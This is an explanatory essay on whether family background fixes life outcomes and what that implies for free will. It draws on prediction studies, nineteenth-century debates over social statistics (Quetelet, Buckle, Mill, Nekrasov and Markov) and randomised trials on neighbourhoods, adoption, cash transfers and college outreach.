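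In other cases the important fact already existed, but the survey missed it or recorded it too crudely. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning and her grandparents helped her get into a better school. The model predicted a grade average of 3.04, and she got 3.75. At age 9, Hennessey said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. Her mother ignored her, fought with her and sometimes threw her out. The home lives of other children who gave that answer were nothing like hers. The model predicted 2.71, and she got 1.25.

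A longer questionnaire may not improve the forecast, because each extra question makes the model harder to estimate. With 12,942 yes-or-no questions, there are 2^12,942 possible sets of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Researchers can't observe the average outcome for each set, so they have to rely on simplifying assumptions. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and considered only their separate and pairwise effects, researchers would have to estimate 500,500 quantities from about 2,000 families. Adding questions would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error, while adding families would reduce only the learning error.

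This is consistent with the group differences described earlier. Lundberg and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate a group's average accurately even when its members vary widely.

### Whether better data could make lives predictable

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object that the error Lundberg and colleagues call "irreducible" is irreducible only for a given list of facts. If the survey had asked about Lola's neighbour, some of that error would have disappeared. Yan and Rahal distinguish epistemic error, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric error, which comes from randomness in the world and would remain however much we knew. A failed forecast doesn't show how much of its error is of each kind, so they argue that nobody can tell how close today's models are to the real limit. Lives that look unpredictable now might be easy to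 predict with data that nobody collects yet.

There is some evidence that new kinds of data improve forecasts. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports that essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments, or better. An essay can contain details that a four-option question leaves out.

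Yan and Rahal are right that a failed forecast doesn't prove that a life is unpredictable in principle. Lundberg and colleagues don't really disagree, since they define irreducible error relative to a particular task and say that changing the task can reduce it. The births study comes closest to measuring a true limit, but Sivak and colleagues accept that a better understanding of biology might explain some of what they treat as chance. They doubt this would help in practice, because a forecaster would need to know about events inside individual cells in a particular month.

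But the possibility of a perfect forecast is not enough to establish step 2. If a future model forecast Dana's life perfectly from her genes, her friendships and a daily record of her thoughts, that would not show that her background had fixed it, because most of the model's information would be about things other than her family's income. Such a forecast would bring the argument closer to Sapolsky's, which is based on everything that has ever shaped a person. Yan and Rahal also allow that some outcomes may be truly random, so their point gives no reason to expect that such a model will ever exist. On present evidence, step 2 is false for the outcomes researchers have tested, even when "background" means thousands of facts about a childhood.

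### What the forecasts show about choice

What the models miss is not necessarily free will. Bella did not choose her father's death, and a couple trying for a baby can't choose the month they conceive, but Charles could perhaps have turned off his game. All three appear in the data the same way, as outcomes the model got wrong.

High accuracy is also poor evidence that people lack choice. Cantrell and colleagues could predict whether a caregiver was married to the child's other parent about as well as they could predict the child's height. Children don't choose their height, but couples stay married partly because both people keep deciding to. Those decisions are predictable because what the couple wants is fairly stable.

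The births study makes this clearer, because its best forecasts relied on asking people about their plans. When a woman says she intends to have a child within three years and then has one, the forecast is usually right because she acted on her intention. If she had changed her mind, it would probably have been wrong. A free will sceptic can reply that her intention also had causes she did not choose. No forecasting study can rule that out, but the objection would apply just as much to a woman whose plans nobody could predict.

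## What stable social statistics imply about individual choice

Forecasters can often predict quite accurately how many people will marry next year, even when they cannot predict which people will. This regularity offers another way to defend step 2 of the argument, the claim that background fixes what it predicts. If the marriage rate is fixed in advance, perhaps whether each person marries is fixed too.

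The philosopher Immanuel Kant had noticed the pattern by 1784. In *Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Aim*, he pointed out that the yearly tables of large countries showed marriages and births following constant laws, even though people's free will has a great influence on marriages, and therefore on births. He compared these laws to those of the weather, which is hard to forecast for a single day but keeps crops growing and rivers flowing year after year. Kant thought that human actions, as observable events, follow natural laws whatever the truth about the will behind them, and he did not conclude that people lack free will.

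### Quetelet and the budget of the scaffold

The debate over social statistics and free will began in earnest when governments started publishing large amounts of such data. Hacking (1983), in *Nineteenth Century Cracks in the Concept of Determinism*, dates this to the 1820s, when Paris began publishing figures on suicide and the French justice ministry began counting crimes and convictions. Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer, analyzed these figures using the methods astronomers used to average out observational errors.

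Quetelet's 1831 study, translated as *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* (1984), lists 241 manslaughters in France in 1826, then 234, 227 and 231 in the next three years. Most of these killings followed unplanned brawls, which made the steady total more surprising to him. The weapons hardly changed either, with rifles accounting for 47, 52, 54 and 54 deaths. He wrote of "a budget which one pays with frightening regularity", consisting of prisons, prison ships and scaffolds. The smaller categories were less regular than he implied. Deaths from kicks and punches fell from 28 to 12 in one year and then rose to 21.

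Quetelet later found the same steadiness in marriages. *Statistics and Free Will*, by Kourkoulos and Tzanakis, describes his 1847 paper on Belgium, where the number of widowers marrying widows in the towns was 231, 221, 224, 244 and 226 in five successive years. A small but steady number of men under 30 married women over 60. Quetelet remarked that such a man could think the matter over and use his free will fully.

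Quetelet argued that free will can be at work in every marriage without making the total number of marriages fluctuate, because individual choices push the total in both directions and cancel out. One man loses his job and puts off his wedding, while another finds a job and brings his forward. The total therefore reflects causes common to everyone, such as customs and the state of the economy. In 1836 a French writer on population, d'Angeville, complained that free will now seemed to exist "only in theory". Quetelet replied that it still applies to individuals but has no influence on society as a whole.

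Quetelet was not always this careful. He also wrote that society prepares the crime and the guilty person is only its instrument. His argument that the effects of individual choices cancel out in large totals does not support this much stronger claim, because those effects are still present in each case.

There was also less to explain than Quetelet thought. Suppose millions of people each have their own tiny chance of killing someone, independently of everyone else, and this produces 233 killings in an average year. Chance alone would then make the yearly total vary by about the square root of 233, or 15. The French totals varied by about 6. Chance would produce a spread that small roughly one time in fourteen, so four years of figures are weak evidence that anything was holding the number steady. Some of the Belgian figures varied more than chance would suggest. The number of men aged 25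 to 30 who married in towns typically varied by 77 a year, while chance alone would have produced a variation of 51.

### Buckle and the missing quota

The English historian Henry Thomas Buckle went further, arguing in *History of Civilization in England* (1857) that statistics prove human actions to be subject to laws as fixed as those of the physical world. His examples included murder, marriage and even forgetfulness, since the proportion of letter-writers in London and Paris who forgot to address their letters stayed about the same from year to year. He wrote that in a given state of society a certain number of people must end their own lives, and that neither love of life nor fear of an afterlife could even reduce that number.

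In Charles Dickens's *Hard Times* (1854), Tom Gradgrind uses a statistical law to excuse his theft. When his father, a schoolmaster who believes in statistics, discovers the crime, Tom reminds him that a certain proportion of people in positions of trust will be dishonest, and asks, "How can I help laws?"

In his excuse, Tom treats a rate as a quota. Dana, a hypothetical school leaver, lives in a town where about 300 of the 1,000 school leavers (30%) apply to college each year, and she is inclined not to apply. If she changes her mind, there will be one more applicant than there would have been, and nobody else has to withdraw to restore the 30%. Nobody would notice the difference either, because if each student independently has a 30% chance of applying, the total will typically vary by about 14 from year to year.

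Unlike a stable statistic, a real quota limits how many people can have an outcome. If the local college has only 300 places, admitting one student can mean turning another away. Income ranks are stricter still, because the richest fifth contains exactly one person in five by definition. If Dana moves into it, someone else must move out. Neither quota determines who will have the outcome or limits how many people can choose to try for it.

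In a chapter of *A System of Logic* written after Buckle's book appeared, John Stuart Mill gave the classic reply to people who supposed that if one murderer had held back, some innocent person would have had to commit "an extra murder to make up the average". Mill argued that every murder results both from general causes that act on the whole country, such as education and the economy, and from special causes that act on the individual, such as temperament, companions and temptations. A count covering millions of people includes nearly every combination of special causes, so their effects balance out and the yearly total reflects the general causes.

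We therefore cannot tell from the total how strong the special causes are, because they would balance out whether they were weak or overwhelming. Mill believed that they were usually much stronger than the general causes in any particular murder, but he could not have learned that from the murder rate. Measuring their strength requires data on individuals, such as those used in the forecasting studies, where thousands of facts about each teenager's childhood left most of the differences between teenagers unexplained.

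In Mill's other example, a man in a storm at sea concludes that there is no point in trying to save himself, because roughly the same number of people die in shipwrecks every year. But that number would be higher if people in shipwrecks didn't try to survive. Buckle's remark about suicide has the same fault. A steady suicide rate doesn't show that love of life has no effect, because the rate would be higher without it.

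The logician John Venn also attacked Buckle. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), he quoted a deterministic passage from Buckle, called it "very absurd" as it stood, and warned that such views were probably spreading along with the study of statistics. Hacking considers Venn's the wisest of the refutations.

William Farr gave a more practical reply, arguing that the regularity of the figures doesn't support fatalism because people can change the conditions that produce them. Farr ran much of the work of the office that registered births and deaths in England and Wales, and the regularity impressed him as much as it did Buckle. He told an international congress of statisticians in 1860 that fires, wrecks, deaths and crimes follow laws as invariable as gravitation. But when a mine is ventilated for the first time, he said, "you substitute one law of accidents for another".

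In 1867 the German philosopher Moritz Wilhelm Drobisch published a tract against the economist Adolf Wagner and other writers who had used Quetelet's tables to argue for determinism. Drobisch questioned whether social rates were as stable as they seemed. He had more years of data than Quetelet had started with, and they showed that many rates vary a good deal. German mathematicians later developed tests of whether a series of totals varies more or less than it would if the events were independent. Such tests could help detect a real quota, because if every extra murder prevented another one, the yearly totals would vary less than they would by chance.

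Mill and Farr had exposed the quota fallacy, but both still took stable totals as a sign that causes fix human actions. Mill called the regularity a "brilliant confirmation" of the theory that invariable laws govern what people do, although he counted people's own conscious efforts among the causes that form their characters. The French philosopher Charles Renouvier had already noticed the weakness in this inference. He argued that a free act looks just like a lottery draw from the outside, and that a long run of such draws is also regular. A regular total could therefore come from free acts that no law had fixed.

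### Nekrasov's proof of free will

Renouvier relied on the law of large numbers, which the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli had proved in a book published in 1713. In its simplest form, the law concerns repeated trials that do not affect one another and all have the same chance *p* of success. As the number of trials grows, the probability that the observed share of successes differs from *p* by more than any chosen margin shrinks towards zero. In one of Bernoulli's examples, *p* is 60%, and he wanted odds of 1,000 to 1 that the observed share would lie between 58% and 62%. *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers* (Seneta, 2013) calculates that this takes 6,491 trials.

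Bernoulli was a Calvinist who believed in predestination. Nearly two centuries later, Pavel Nekrasov, a Moscow mathematician who had trained at a Russian Orthodox seminary, used Bernoulli's theorem to defend free will. *Statistical Regularity and Free Will* (Seneta, 2003) describes how Nekrasov took over Quetelet's project in 1902 but made people's independence from one another the main cause of statistical regularity. *First Links in the Markov Chain* (American Scientist, 2013) explains his reasoning roughly as follows.

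1. Voluntary acts are like independent events, with no causal links between them.
2. The law of large numbers applies only to independent events.
3. Crime rates and similar statistics obey the law of large numbers.
4. So the acts behind them are independent and voluntary.

Buckle took stable rates as proof that laws govern human action, while Nekrasov took them as proof that people act freely.

Andrei Markov, a mathematician in St Petersburg who disliked both Nekrasov's politics and his religion, attacked the second step. The issue comes down to one formula. Suppose we observe *n* events and write 1 for each that happens and 0 for each that does not. The average of these numbers is the observed rate, and its variance measures how far the rate tends to stray from its expected value:

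Variance of the average = (sum of the separate variances + 2 × sum of the covariances) ÷ n²

A covariance measures how far two events tend to go together, and the formula includes one for every pair. If the events are independent, every covariance is zero. The sum of the variances then grows in proportion to *n*, while the divisor grows in proportion to *n* squared, so the variance of the average shrinks towards zero and the rate stabilises. Nekrasov correctly saw that this requires only that each pair of events be independent, a weaker condition than mathematicians had previously assumed. Seneta regards that as an important advance. But Nekrasov then wrongly claimed that pairwise independence is also necessary. The variance of the average still shrinks towards zero if the sum of the covariances grows more slowly than *n* squared.

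### A chain that settles at one third

In 1906 Markov proved that rates can stabilize even when events depend on one another. He used a process now called a Markov chain, in which the probability of moving to each state depends only on the present state.

In a hypothetical population, each person either attends an evening class in a given month (1) or does not (0). Someone who is not attending has a 0.05 chance of attending next month. Someone who is attending has a 0.10 chance of stopping, and so a 0.90 chance of continuing. A person's months are far from independent, since someone who attends this month is eighteen times as likely to attend next month as someone who doesn't.

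If *s* is the share of people attending this month, the expected share next month is

0.90s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.05 + 0.85s

The share stops changing when *s* = 0.05 + 0.85*s*, which gives *s* = 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or one third. At that point, as many people start as stop each month. Out of 3,000 people, 1,000 are attending and 100 of them stop, while 2,000 are not attending and 100 of them start. Whatever the initial share, its distance from one third shrinks by 15% each month.

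| Months elapsed | Share attending if nobody attends at first | Share attending if everybody attends at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 18.5% | 62.9% |
| 10 | 26.8% | 46.5% |
| 20 | 32.0% | 35.9% |
| 40 | 33.3% | 33.4% |

One person's attendance over a very long period also averages one third. Once the chain has settled, the covariance between two months that are *k* months apart is 2/9 × 0.85^k, which shrinks quickly as *k* grows. Summing these covariances gives a variance for the average about twelve times as large as it would be for independent months. The average therefore still converges to one third, but it needs about twelve times as many months to reach the same precision.

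Some kinds of dependence do prevent this. If nobody ever started or stopped, the share would stay where it began. Markov excluded such cases by requiring every change of state to have some chance of happening. For chains that met this requirement, he concluded that the law of large numbers does not require independence.

The paper does not mention Nekrasov, but in a 1912 rebuke, translated in Nekrasov's *Theory of Probability* (2004), Markov confirmed that he had written it with Nekrasov's error in mind. According to American Scientist, Nekrasov had to retreat from his claim. Markov later tested his idea on the first 20,000 letters of Alexander Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*. About 43% were vowels, so there would have been about 3,731 pairs of adjacent vowels if neighbouring letters were independent, but Markov counted 1,104.

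Nekrasov's argument also wrongly equated statistical independence with voluntary action. Two friends who talk each other into applying to college make linked decisions, but both may still be choosing freely. Radium atoms decay independently of one another without choosing to. So even if Nekrasov had been right that stable rates require independent events, he would not have shown that the events were free acts.

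### The same rate from free, linked and determined acts

Determined acts can also produce a stable rate. Suppose that the past has already settled which seventeen-year-olds in a large country will apply to college, and that 30% will and 70% won't. A town whose 1,000 school leavers each year are a random sample of that country's will have about 300 applicants, give or take 14. In another country nothing settles the matter in advance, and every student has a 30% chance of applying. A town of the same size there will have yearly totals with the same average and the same spread, so nobody could tell from the totals which country a town was in, however many years they covered.

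Attendance can also settle at 30% when each person's decision depends on their previous one. If people outside the evening class had a 0.03 chance of starting and those in it had a 0.07 chance of stopping, the share attending would settle at 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.07), or 30%.

We would learn more from following individuals over time than from totals. In the evening class, for example, a researcher could see that the same people tend to attend month after month. But this would show only that they have a habit, which they may or may not keep up freely. A lack of any pattern would not prove that the choices were undetermined, just as it does not for the billiard ball. Libertarians also have to answer whether undetermined choices would have steady odds at all. We should expect a stable rate under several conflicting accounts of choice, so Buckle and Nekrasov were both wrong to think that it supported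 theirs.

### What Quetelet got right

Quetelet was right that social conditions affect how many people act in a certain way. In his marriage figures, the most common age for brides differed by as much as two years between Belgian provinces, and the difference appeared every year. Local custom explains this much better than thousands of brides in one province each happening to have private reasons for marrying later. But custom can influence a bride's decision without determining it.

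Mill used the same kind of comparison against Buckle. He argued that tables from one country over a few years look constant because the general causes hardly change in that time. Rates differ greatly between countries and between centuries. The chain shows how a rate can change. If a cheaper evening class raised the chance of starting from 0.05 to 0.10 and the chance of stopping stayed the same, the share attending would settle at a half instead of a third. Nobody could predict which people would account for the increase, and none of them would have been forced to enrol.

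Quetelet accepted that people can change these conditions. He thought they have a moral power to alter the laws that govern them, though it works slowly, and he presented his budget of prisons and scaffolds as something to reduce. A low rate of college applications among students like Dana may therefore be a good reason to look for obstacles they share, such as cost or poor advice, but it is no reason to think that she in particular can't apply.

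However, knowing that a rate is stable is not enough to identify its causes. Many people in France believed that ignorance was the main cause of crime. Quetelet printed a letter from the lawyer André-Michel Guerry, who had tested this belief by comparing crime and literacy across five regions of the country. In 1829 there was one crime against the person for every 11,277 inhabitants in the south and one for every 23,759 in the west, and the south had the highest rate in each of the five years he examined. Yet fewer young people could read and write in the west and centre, where such crimes were much rarer.

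## How background works and what deliberate effort changes

Two towns can have equally low college application rates for different reasons. In one, the nearest college may be 150 miles away. In the other, a college may be nearby, but most students wrongly believe they can't afford it. A letter explaining the real price could raise the rate in the second town but would have little effect in the first.

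### Five routes from background to outcome

Family background could affect how Dana's life goes through any of the following:

1. The options she has. If her high school teaches no calculus, she can't enter an engineering programme that requires it.
2. What each option costs her. An unpaid internship is cheap for a student whose parents cover her rent.
3. What she knows and expects. If nobody in her family went to college, she may not know that students like her rarely pay the advertised price.
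4. Her skills and preferences, such as how well she writes or how much she would mind leaving home.
5. The return on a choice. She and a richer classmate may earn the same degree, but the classmate's uncle is hiring.

Costs, knowledge and preferences mostly work by changing which option looks best to Dana, so they affect her life only if she then decides differently. Background also affects her in ways that don't depend on her decisions. She can't choose an option she doesn't have, and unequal returns can leave her with less than a classmate who makes the same choices. Skills affect both her choices and their results, since a weak writer is less likely to apply and less likely to graduate if she does.

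An unequal return can still influence a choice if people expect it. If Dana has watched her cousin drop out of college with debts, she has some reason to think that college pays off less often for people like her.

### An invented example

Suppose 80% of rich students apply to college and 75% of those applicants finish a degree, while 30% of poor students apply and 50% of those finish. Multiplying the two shares gives a graduation rate of 60% for rich students and 15% for poor students.

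| Group | Share who apply | Share of applicants who finish | Graduation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich students | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Poor students | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Poor students, if they applied as often as rich ones | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Poor students, if applicants finished as often as rich ones | 30% | 75% | 22.5% |

The gap in graduation is 45 percentage points. Equalising application rates alone would close 25 points of it, and equalising finishing rates alone would close 7.5. The remaining 12.5 points would close only if both rates were equal. There is therefore no single figure for how much of the gap is due to applying, which accounts for 25 points if application rates are equalised first and 37.5 if finishing rates are equalised first.

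The 40% figure depends on the extra applicants finishing as often as those who apply now. If the extra applicants are less well prepared and only 30% of them would finish, the graduation rate would rise to 30% instead.

The finishing rates also affect how sensible it is to apply. For a student with a 50% chance of finishing, applying is worthwhile on average only if she would gain more from a degree than she would lose by dropping out. With a 75% chance, it is worthwhile even if she would gain only a little over a third of what she would lose. Two students with different chances of finishing could therefore reason equally well about the same college and reach opposite decisions.

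### Moving to another neighbourhood

In real data, the routes are mixed together. Randomised trials help because they change one part of people's circumstances by lottery, so the groups are alike at the start. In the 1990s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran a trial called Moving to Opportunity, with 4,604 low-income families who lived in public or subsidised housing in very poor parts of five cities. One group received counselling and a rent voucher, which for the first year they could use only in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate below 10%. Another received an ordinary voucher with no such limit, and a control group received no voucher.

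Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, used tax records to follow the children into adulthood. Among those who were under 13 at the time of the lottery, the group offered restricted vouchers earned $1,624 a year more in their mid-twenties than the control group. Only 48% of the families offered a voucher used it. If the offer made no difference to the other families, the whole gain came from the children who moved, so the effect of moving was about twice as large. It is estimated at $3,477 a year, or 31% of the control group's average income. The voucher offer also raised college attendance between the ages of 18 and 20 from 16.5% to 19%.

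Teenagers did not benefit. Those aged 13 to 18 at the time of the lottery earned $967 a year less if their family was in the restricted-voucher group, although this difference could easily be due to chance. Parents did not earn more either, but earlier studies found that their physical and mental health improved. One explanation is that every childhood year in a better neighbourhood helps, but moving far away disrupts friendships and schooling, and a 15-year-old has too few childhood years left for the benefit to outweigh the disruption. The trial can't confirm this, because the children who moved youngest also spent longest in the new neighbourhood.

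Earlier researchers had found no economic gains in this trial, and a gain in one subgroup can appear by chance when researchers test many. But Chetty and his co-authors had reason to expect an effect on young children because of their own study of more than five million families who moved. The result also held after they corrected for the number of subgroups that researchers had examined.

Later studies of other programmes fit the same pattern. Opportunity Insights' *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods* (2026) covers HOPE VI, a federal programme that rebuilt public housing and brought in better-off neighbours. Each year a child spent in the rebuilt housing raised their adult earnings by 2.8%, but the adults there gained nothing. *The Long-Run Effects of America's Largest Residential Racial Desegregation Program* reports that when the Gautreaux programme in Chicago placed families in mostly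 white neighbourhoods, their children earned more over their lifetimes and built up more wealth.

So the neighbourhood part of family background affects how people's lives go, as well as predicting it. But the trial also shows that people don't always use the options they have. Families with ordinary vouchers could have made the same moves as families with restricted ones, but they tended to move to poorer neighbourhoods, and their young children gained only half as much from moving, at $1,723 a year. The restricted vouchers came with help in finding a home, and they couldn't be used in the neighbourhoods that many families would otherwise have picked.

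### Growing up in another family

Brothers and sisters share some of their genes as well as a home, so their similarity can't show the effect of the home alone. Researchers can separate the two by studying adopted children, provided that agencies don't match them to parents who resemble them. Holt International Children's Services, an American agency, placed Korean children with approved families on a first-come, first-served basis. The child a couple got depended on such things as whether their paperwork took eight weeks or nine.

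*How Large Are the Effects from Changes in Family Environment?* (Sacerdote, 2007) compares adoptees raised by highly educated parents in small families with adoptees raised in large families where neither parent had a degree. The first group got three-quarters of a year more schooling on average and were twice as likely to graduate from a college ranked by *U.S. News & World Report*.

He also estimated how much of the variation in schooling comes from the homes that siblings share. Two adopted children in the same family share a home but no genes, so the correlation between them measures the effect of the home. Biological siblings also share about half of the relevant genes. In the standard model, this gives

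Correlation between adoptive siblings = *c*²

Correlation between biological siblings = *c*² + ½*h*²

where *c*² is the share of variation due to the shared home and *h*² is the share due to genes. If adoptive siblings had a correlation of 0.14 and biological siblings one of 0.35, then *h*² would be twice the difference, or 0.42. The remaining 0.44 would come from everything that siblings don't share. The model assumes that genes and homes simply add together, so that a good home helps every child equally.

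Sacerdote estimated *c*² for schooling at 0.14, which implies that a home one standard deviation better would raise a child's schooling by the square root of 0.14, or 0.37 standard deviations. That is about nine months if a standard deviation of schooling is two years. His estimates of *c*² were much higher for college selectivity (0.35) and drinking (0.33). Sacerdote described the effects of parents' education and family size as large. *Adjective-Coefficient Disconnect in Sacerdote* objects that his numbers are much the same as those in mainstream behavioural genetics, and that only the adjectives differ.

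Biological children resemble their parents more than adoptees do. *What Happens When We Randomly Assign Children to Families?*, an earlier analysis of Korean adoptees, found that having a mother with a degree raised an adoptee's chance of graduating from college by 7 percentage points, compared with 26 points for a biological child. Much of the usual association between parents' and children's education therefore seems to come from factors other than the home, most obviously genes, which children also don't choose.

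The adoption studies provide little evidence about severe poverty, because US law required adoptive families to have an income of at least 125% of the poverty line. Sacerdote also relied largely on parents' reports of how their children had turned out, and only 34% of the families answered his first survey.

Wealth seems to depend more directly on the family. *Why Do Wealthy Parents Have Wealthy Children?* (Fagereng, Mogstad and Rønning, 2021) followed 2,254 Korean-born children adopted in infancy by Norwegian couples. Adoptees with wealthier parents became wealthier themselves, though the link was about half as strong as for biological children. Gifts of money from parents and the adoptees' own education, income and financial literacy together explained nearly 40% of the effect, and the gifts were the most important of these factors. Someone whose parents pay the deposit on her flat becomes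 wealthier than her friends without making better decisions than they do.

### Giving poor families more money

If low income itself holds children back, giving their parents money should help. Baby's First Years, an American trial, tested this with 1,000 mothers living below the poverty line, recruited in maternity wards in 2018 and 2019. A lottery assigned 400 of them to receive $333 a month and the other 600 to receive $20 a month, to spend however they liked.

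*The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the children at age 4, when the mothers with the larger payments had received about $16,000. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the seven outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance, which included vocabulary, self-regulation, behaviour problems and early literacy. The trial was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, or 3 points on an IQ scale. It could have missed smaller effects, but the researchers had predicted the direction of six results, and only two went that way.

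The larger payments did lead mothers to spend more on things for their children and more time on early learning activities with them (Gennetian, Duncan and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of a monthly unconditional cash transfer starting at birth*). However, these mothers did not report significantly less hardship, and if anything they were slightly more distressed (Magnuson, Duncan and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing*).

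The reason the children showed no gain is unclear. The payments added 18% to the average mother's income, but high inflation then reduced the payments' buying power by about the same percentage. In 2021 the typical mother in either group was also eligible for around $15,000 in tax credits and pandemic payments, which may have made an extra $313 a month matter less. Noble and colleagues doubt that the pandemic explains the result, because the payments' effect on parents' spending and time was about the same before, during and after it.

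Other studies have found benefits from cash. Noble and colleagues cite American research in which more generous tax credits, with payments of about the same size, raised school-age children's test scores. But parents must work to get those credits, so the gains could come partly from the work. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies testing effects of cash transfers*, which covers low- and middle-income countries, found small gains in children's cognitive and language skills after an average of 3.6 years.

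Newer results from Baby's First Years are mixed. *The impact of a monthly unconditional cash transfer on child brain activity* (Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) found no effect on its main measure of brain activity at age 4. In September 2026, researchers reported a small difference in chemical marks on the children's DNA that scientists use to estimate how fast a body is ageing. Nobody yet knows whether that difference will last, according to a Duke University news report, *Cash transfers to mothers with low income may slow biological aging* (DUPRI). The payments continued until the children were about six, but as of June 2026 the project's *Publications* page listed no results on their development at that age.

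By age four, children from poor families score lower on average than other children. The trial suggests that a moderate amount of extra money is not enough to change this within four years. Some of the differences that parental income predicts may therefore be due to things that usually accompany a low income, such as parents' education or the neighbourhood.

### A letter from the University of Michigan

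In Michigan, researchers changed little except what students knew and how much effort they had to make. The University of Michigan's main campus in Ann Arbor is the state's most selective college and, for the poorest students, also the cheapest four-year one. After grants, a student with family income below $30,000 paid about $3,200 a year there, compared with $12,300 at Eastern Michigan University. Yet most low-income students with good enough grades never applied.

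Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the Gap*, identified about 4,000 high-achieving, low-income students at some 500 high schools and randomly chose half of the schools. The students at those schools got a personal letter that encouraged them to apply to the university and promised four years of free tuition if they were admitted, with no financial aid forms required. The students at the other schools got the university's ordinary brochures. The offer added almost nothing to the aid students could expect, because the university already gave free tuition to nearly everyone with such a low income.

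The letter raised the share of students who applied to Michigan from 26% to 68%, and the share who enrolled at a highly selective college from 12% to 27%. Students who enrolled at Michigan got almost the same aid whether or not they had received the letter.

Previous attempts to inform students about college costs had mostly failed. Dynarski and colleagues describe an experiment in which professional help with financial aid forms raised the share of students who completed two years of college from 40% to 48%, while detailed information about aid had no effect. The Michigan letter seems to have worked because it replaced a likely grant with a certain one and removed the paperwork, though the personal encouragement may also have helped. A second Michigan trial supports this explanation. According to the Ford School's *Michelmore and research team find unconditional, pre-admission free tuition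 policies are most effective* (2022), an offer worked best when it came before admission and had no conditions.

The follow-up study, *Degrees of Mobility* (Burland, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), found that 90% of students went to some college whether or not they received the offer. The 2021 study had found that the offer raised overall attendance by about 4 percentage points, but that difference disappeared after colleges fixed mistakes in their enrolment records. The share with a bachelor's degree after six years was also the same in both groups, at 63%. But the offer raised the share with a degree from a highly selective college from 14% to 26%, and somewhat more students finished within four years.

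The students are still too young for reliable earnings data, so Burland and colleagues base their projection on what graduates of each college usually earn. They project that students who went to a University of Michigan campus because of the offer will earn 18 to 25% more. They caution that the real gain may be smaller, because part of the earnings difference between colleges comes from differences in the students who attend them.

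This is strong evidence that family income does not fix whether a student applies. The letter did not change family income, yet the application rate more than doubled. The students without letters could also have applied, and the same aid was available to most of them. Their background had affected their decision through their beliefs and the trouble they expected, and a letter could change both.

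The result doesn't apply directly to Dana, because the students in the trial had an average grade of about 3.8 out of 4 and hers may be too low for Michigan. But it suggests that she should find out what college would actually cost her before deciding she can't afford it.

### What an extra year of school is worth

Students who choose to stay in education may already be more able or more ambitious than those who leave, so comparing their earnings can exaggerate the effect of schooling. Laws that raise the school leaving age avoid this problem because they keep people in school who would not have chosen to stay. In 1947 Britain raised its leaving age from 14 to 15, which forced about half of all pupils to stay longer. Researchers can compare people born just too early for the law to apply with people born slightly later.

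Early studies of this change estimated that an extra year of school raised earnings by about 15%. Devereux and Hart (2010), in *Forced to be Rich?*, used more accurate earnings records and found a gain of 4 to 7% for men and none for women. So even boys who stayed unwillingly seem to have earned more because of the extra year, though the gain was much smaller than economists had thought.

The evidence on mortality is weaker. Lleras-Muney (2005), in *The Relationship Between Education and Adult Mortality in the United States*, used changes in state schooling laws between 1915 and 1939 to estimate that an extra year of school lowered a person's chance of dying over the next ten years by at least 3.6 percentage points, a very large effect. Mazumder later showed that this effect largely disappeared when he allowed for different health trends in different states. Clark and Royer (2013), in *The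 Effect of Education on Adult Mortality and Health*, found that neither the British change of 1947 nor a similar one in 1972 had much effect on death rates. Graduates live much longer than other Americans, but these results suggest that schooling may not be the main reason. A college degree could still do more than a compulsory year of school at the age of 14.

The return on education also differs by background. In *A College Degree Is Worth Less If You Are Raised Poor* (2016), the economist Brad Hershbein compared the career earnings of Americans with a bachelor's degree and those with only a high school diploma. Among people who grew up in low-income families, those with a bachelor's degree earned 91% more. Among people from better-off families, the difference was 162%.

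Part of that difference may be due to which colleges people attend. Burland and colleagues note that half of the students from the poorest fifth of families who attend Michigan's main campus reach the richest fifth as adults, compared with 10% at Grand Rapids Community College. The two colleges admit very different students, so this gap doesn't measure either college's effect on a given student. Still, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues found in *Mobility Report Cards* (2017) that students from rich and poor families who attended the same college had fairly similar earnings afterwards. A degree may be worth less to poor students on average mainly because so few of them graduate from colleges whose graduates earn a lot.

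### Self-control in childhood

So far the changes have come from other people, such as housing officials and university staff. Many people believe that a person's own discipline matters more. The best-known evidence comes from Dunedin in New Zealand, where researchers have followed about 1,000 people since their birth in 1972 and 1973. *A Gradient of Childhood Self-Control Predicts Health, Wealth, and Public Safety* (Moffitt, Arseneault and colleagues, 2011) combined ratings of the children's self-control between the ages of 3 and 11, made by parents, teachers, observers and the children themselves, and then looked at the same people at 32.

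Of the fifth of children with the least self-control, 43% had a criminal conviction by then, compared with 13% of the fifth with the most. The first group also had more health problems and lower incomes. Self-control still predicted these outcomes among people with similar IQs and family backgrounds. Among fraternal twins in a separate British sample, the twin with less self-control at age 5 was more likely to be smoking and doing badly at school by 12. Growing up in different homes can't explain that difference, but genetic differences between the twins might.

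Other data suggest a smaller role for self-control. In the marshmallow test, a researcher leaves a young child alone with a treat and promises a second one if the child can wait. Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018), in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, found that waiting longer at age 4 predicted achievement at 15 only half as strongly as the original study reported. The link shrank by a further two-thirds when they compared children with similar abilities and homes.

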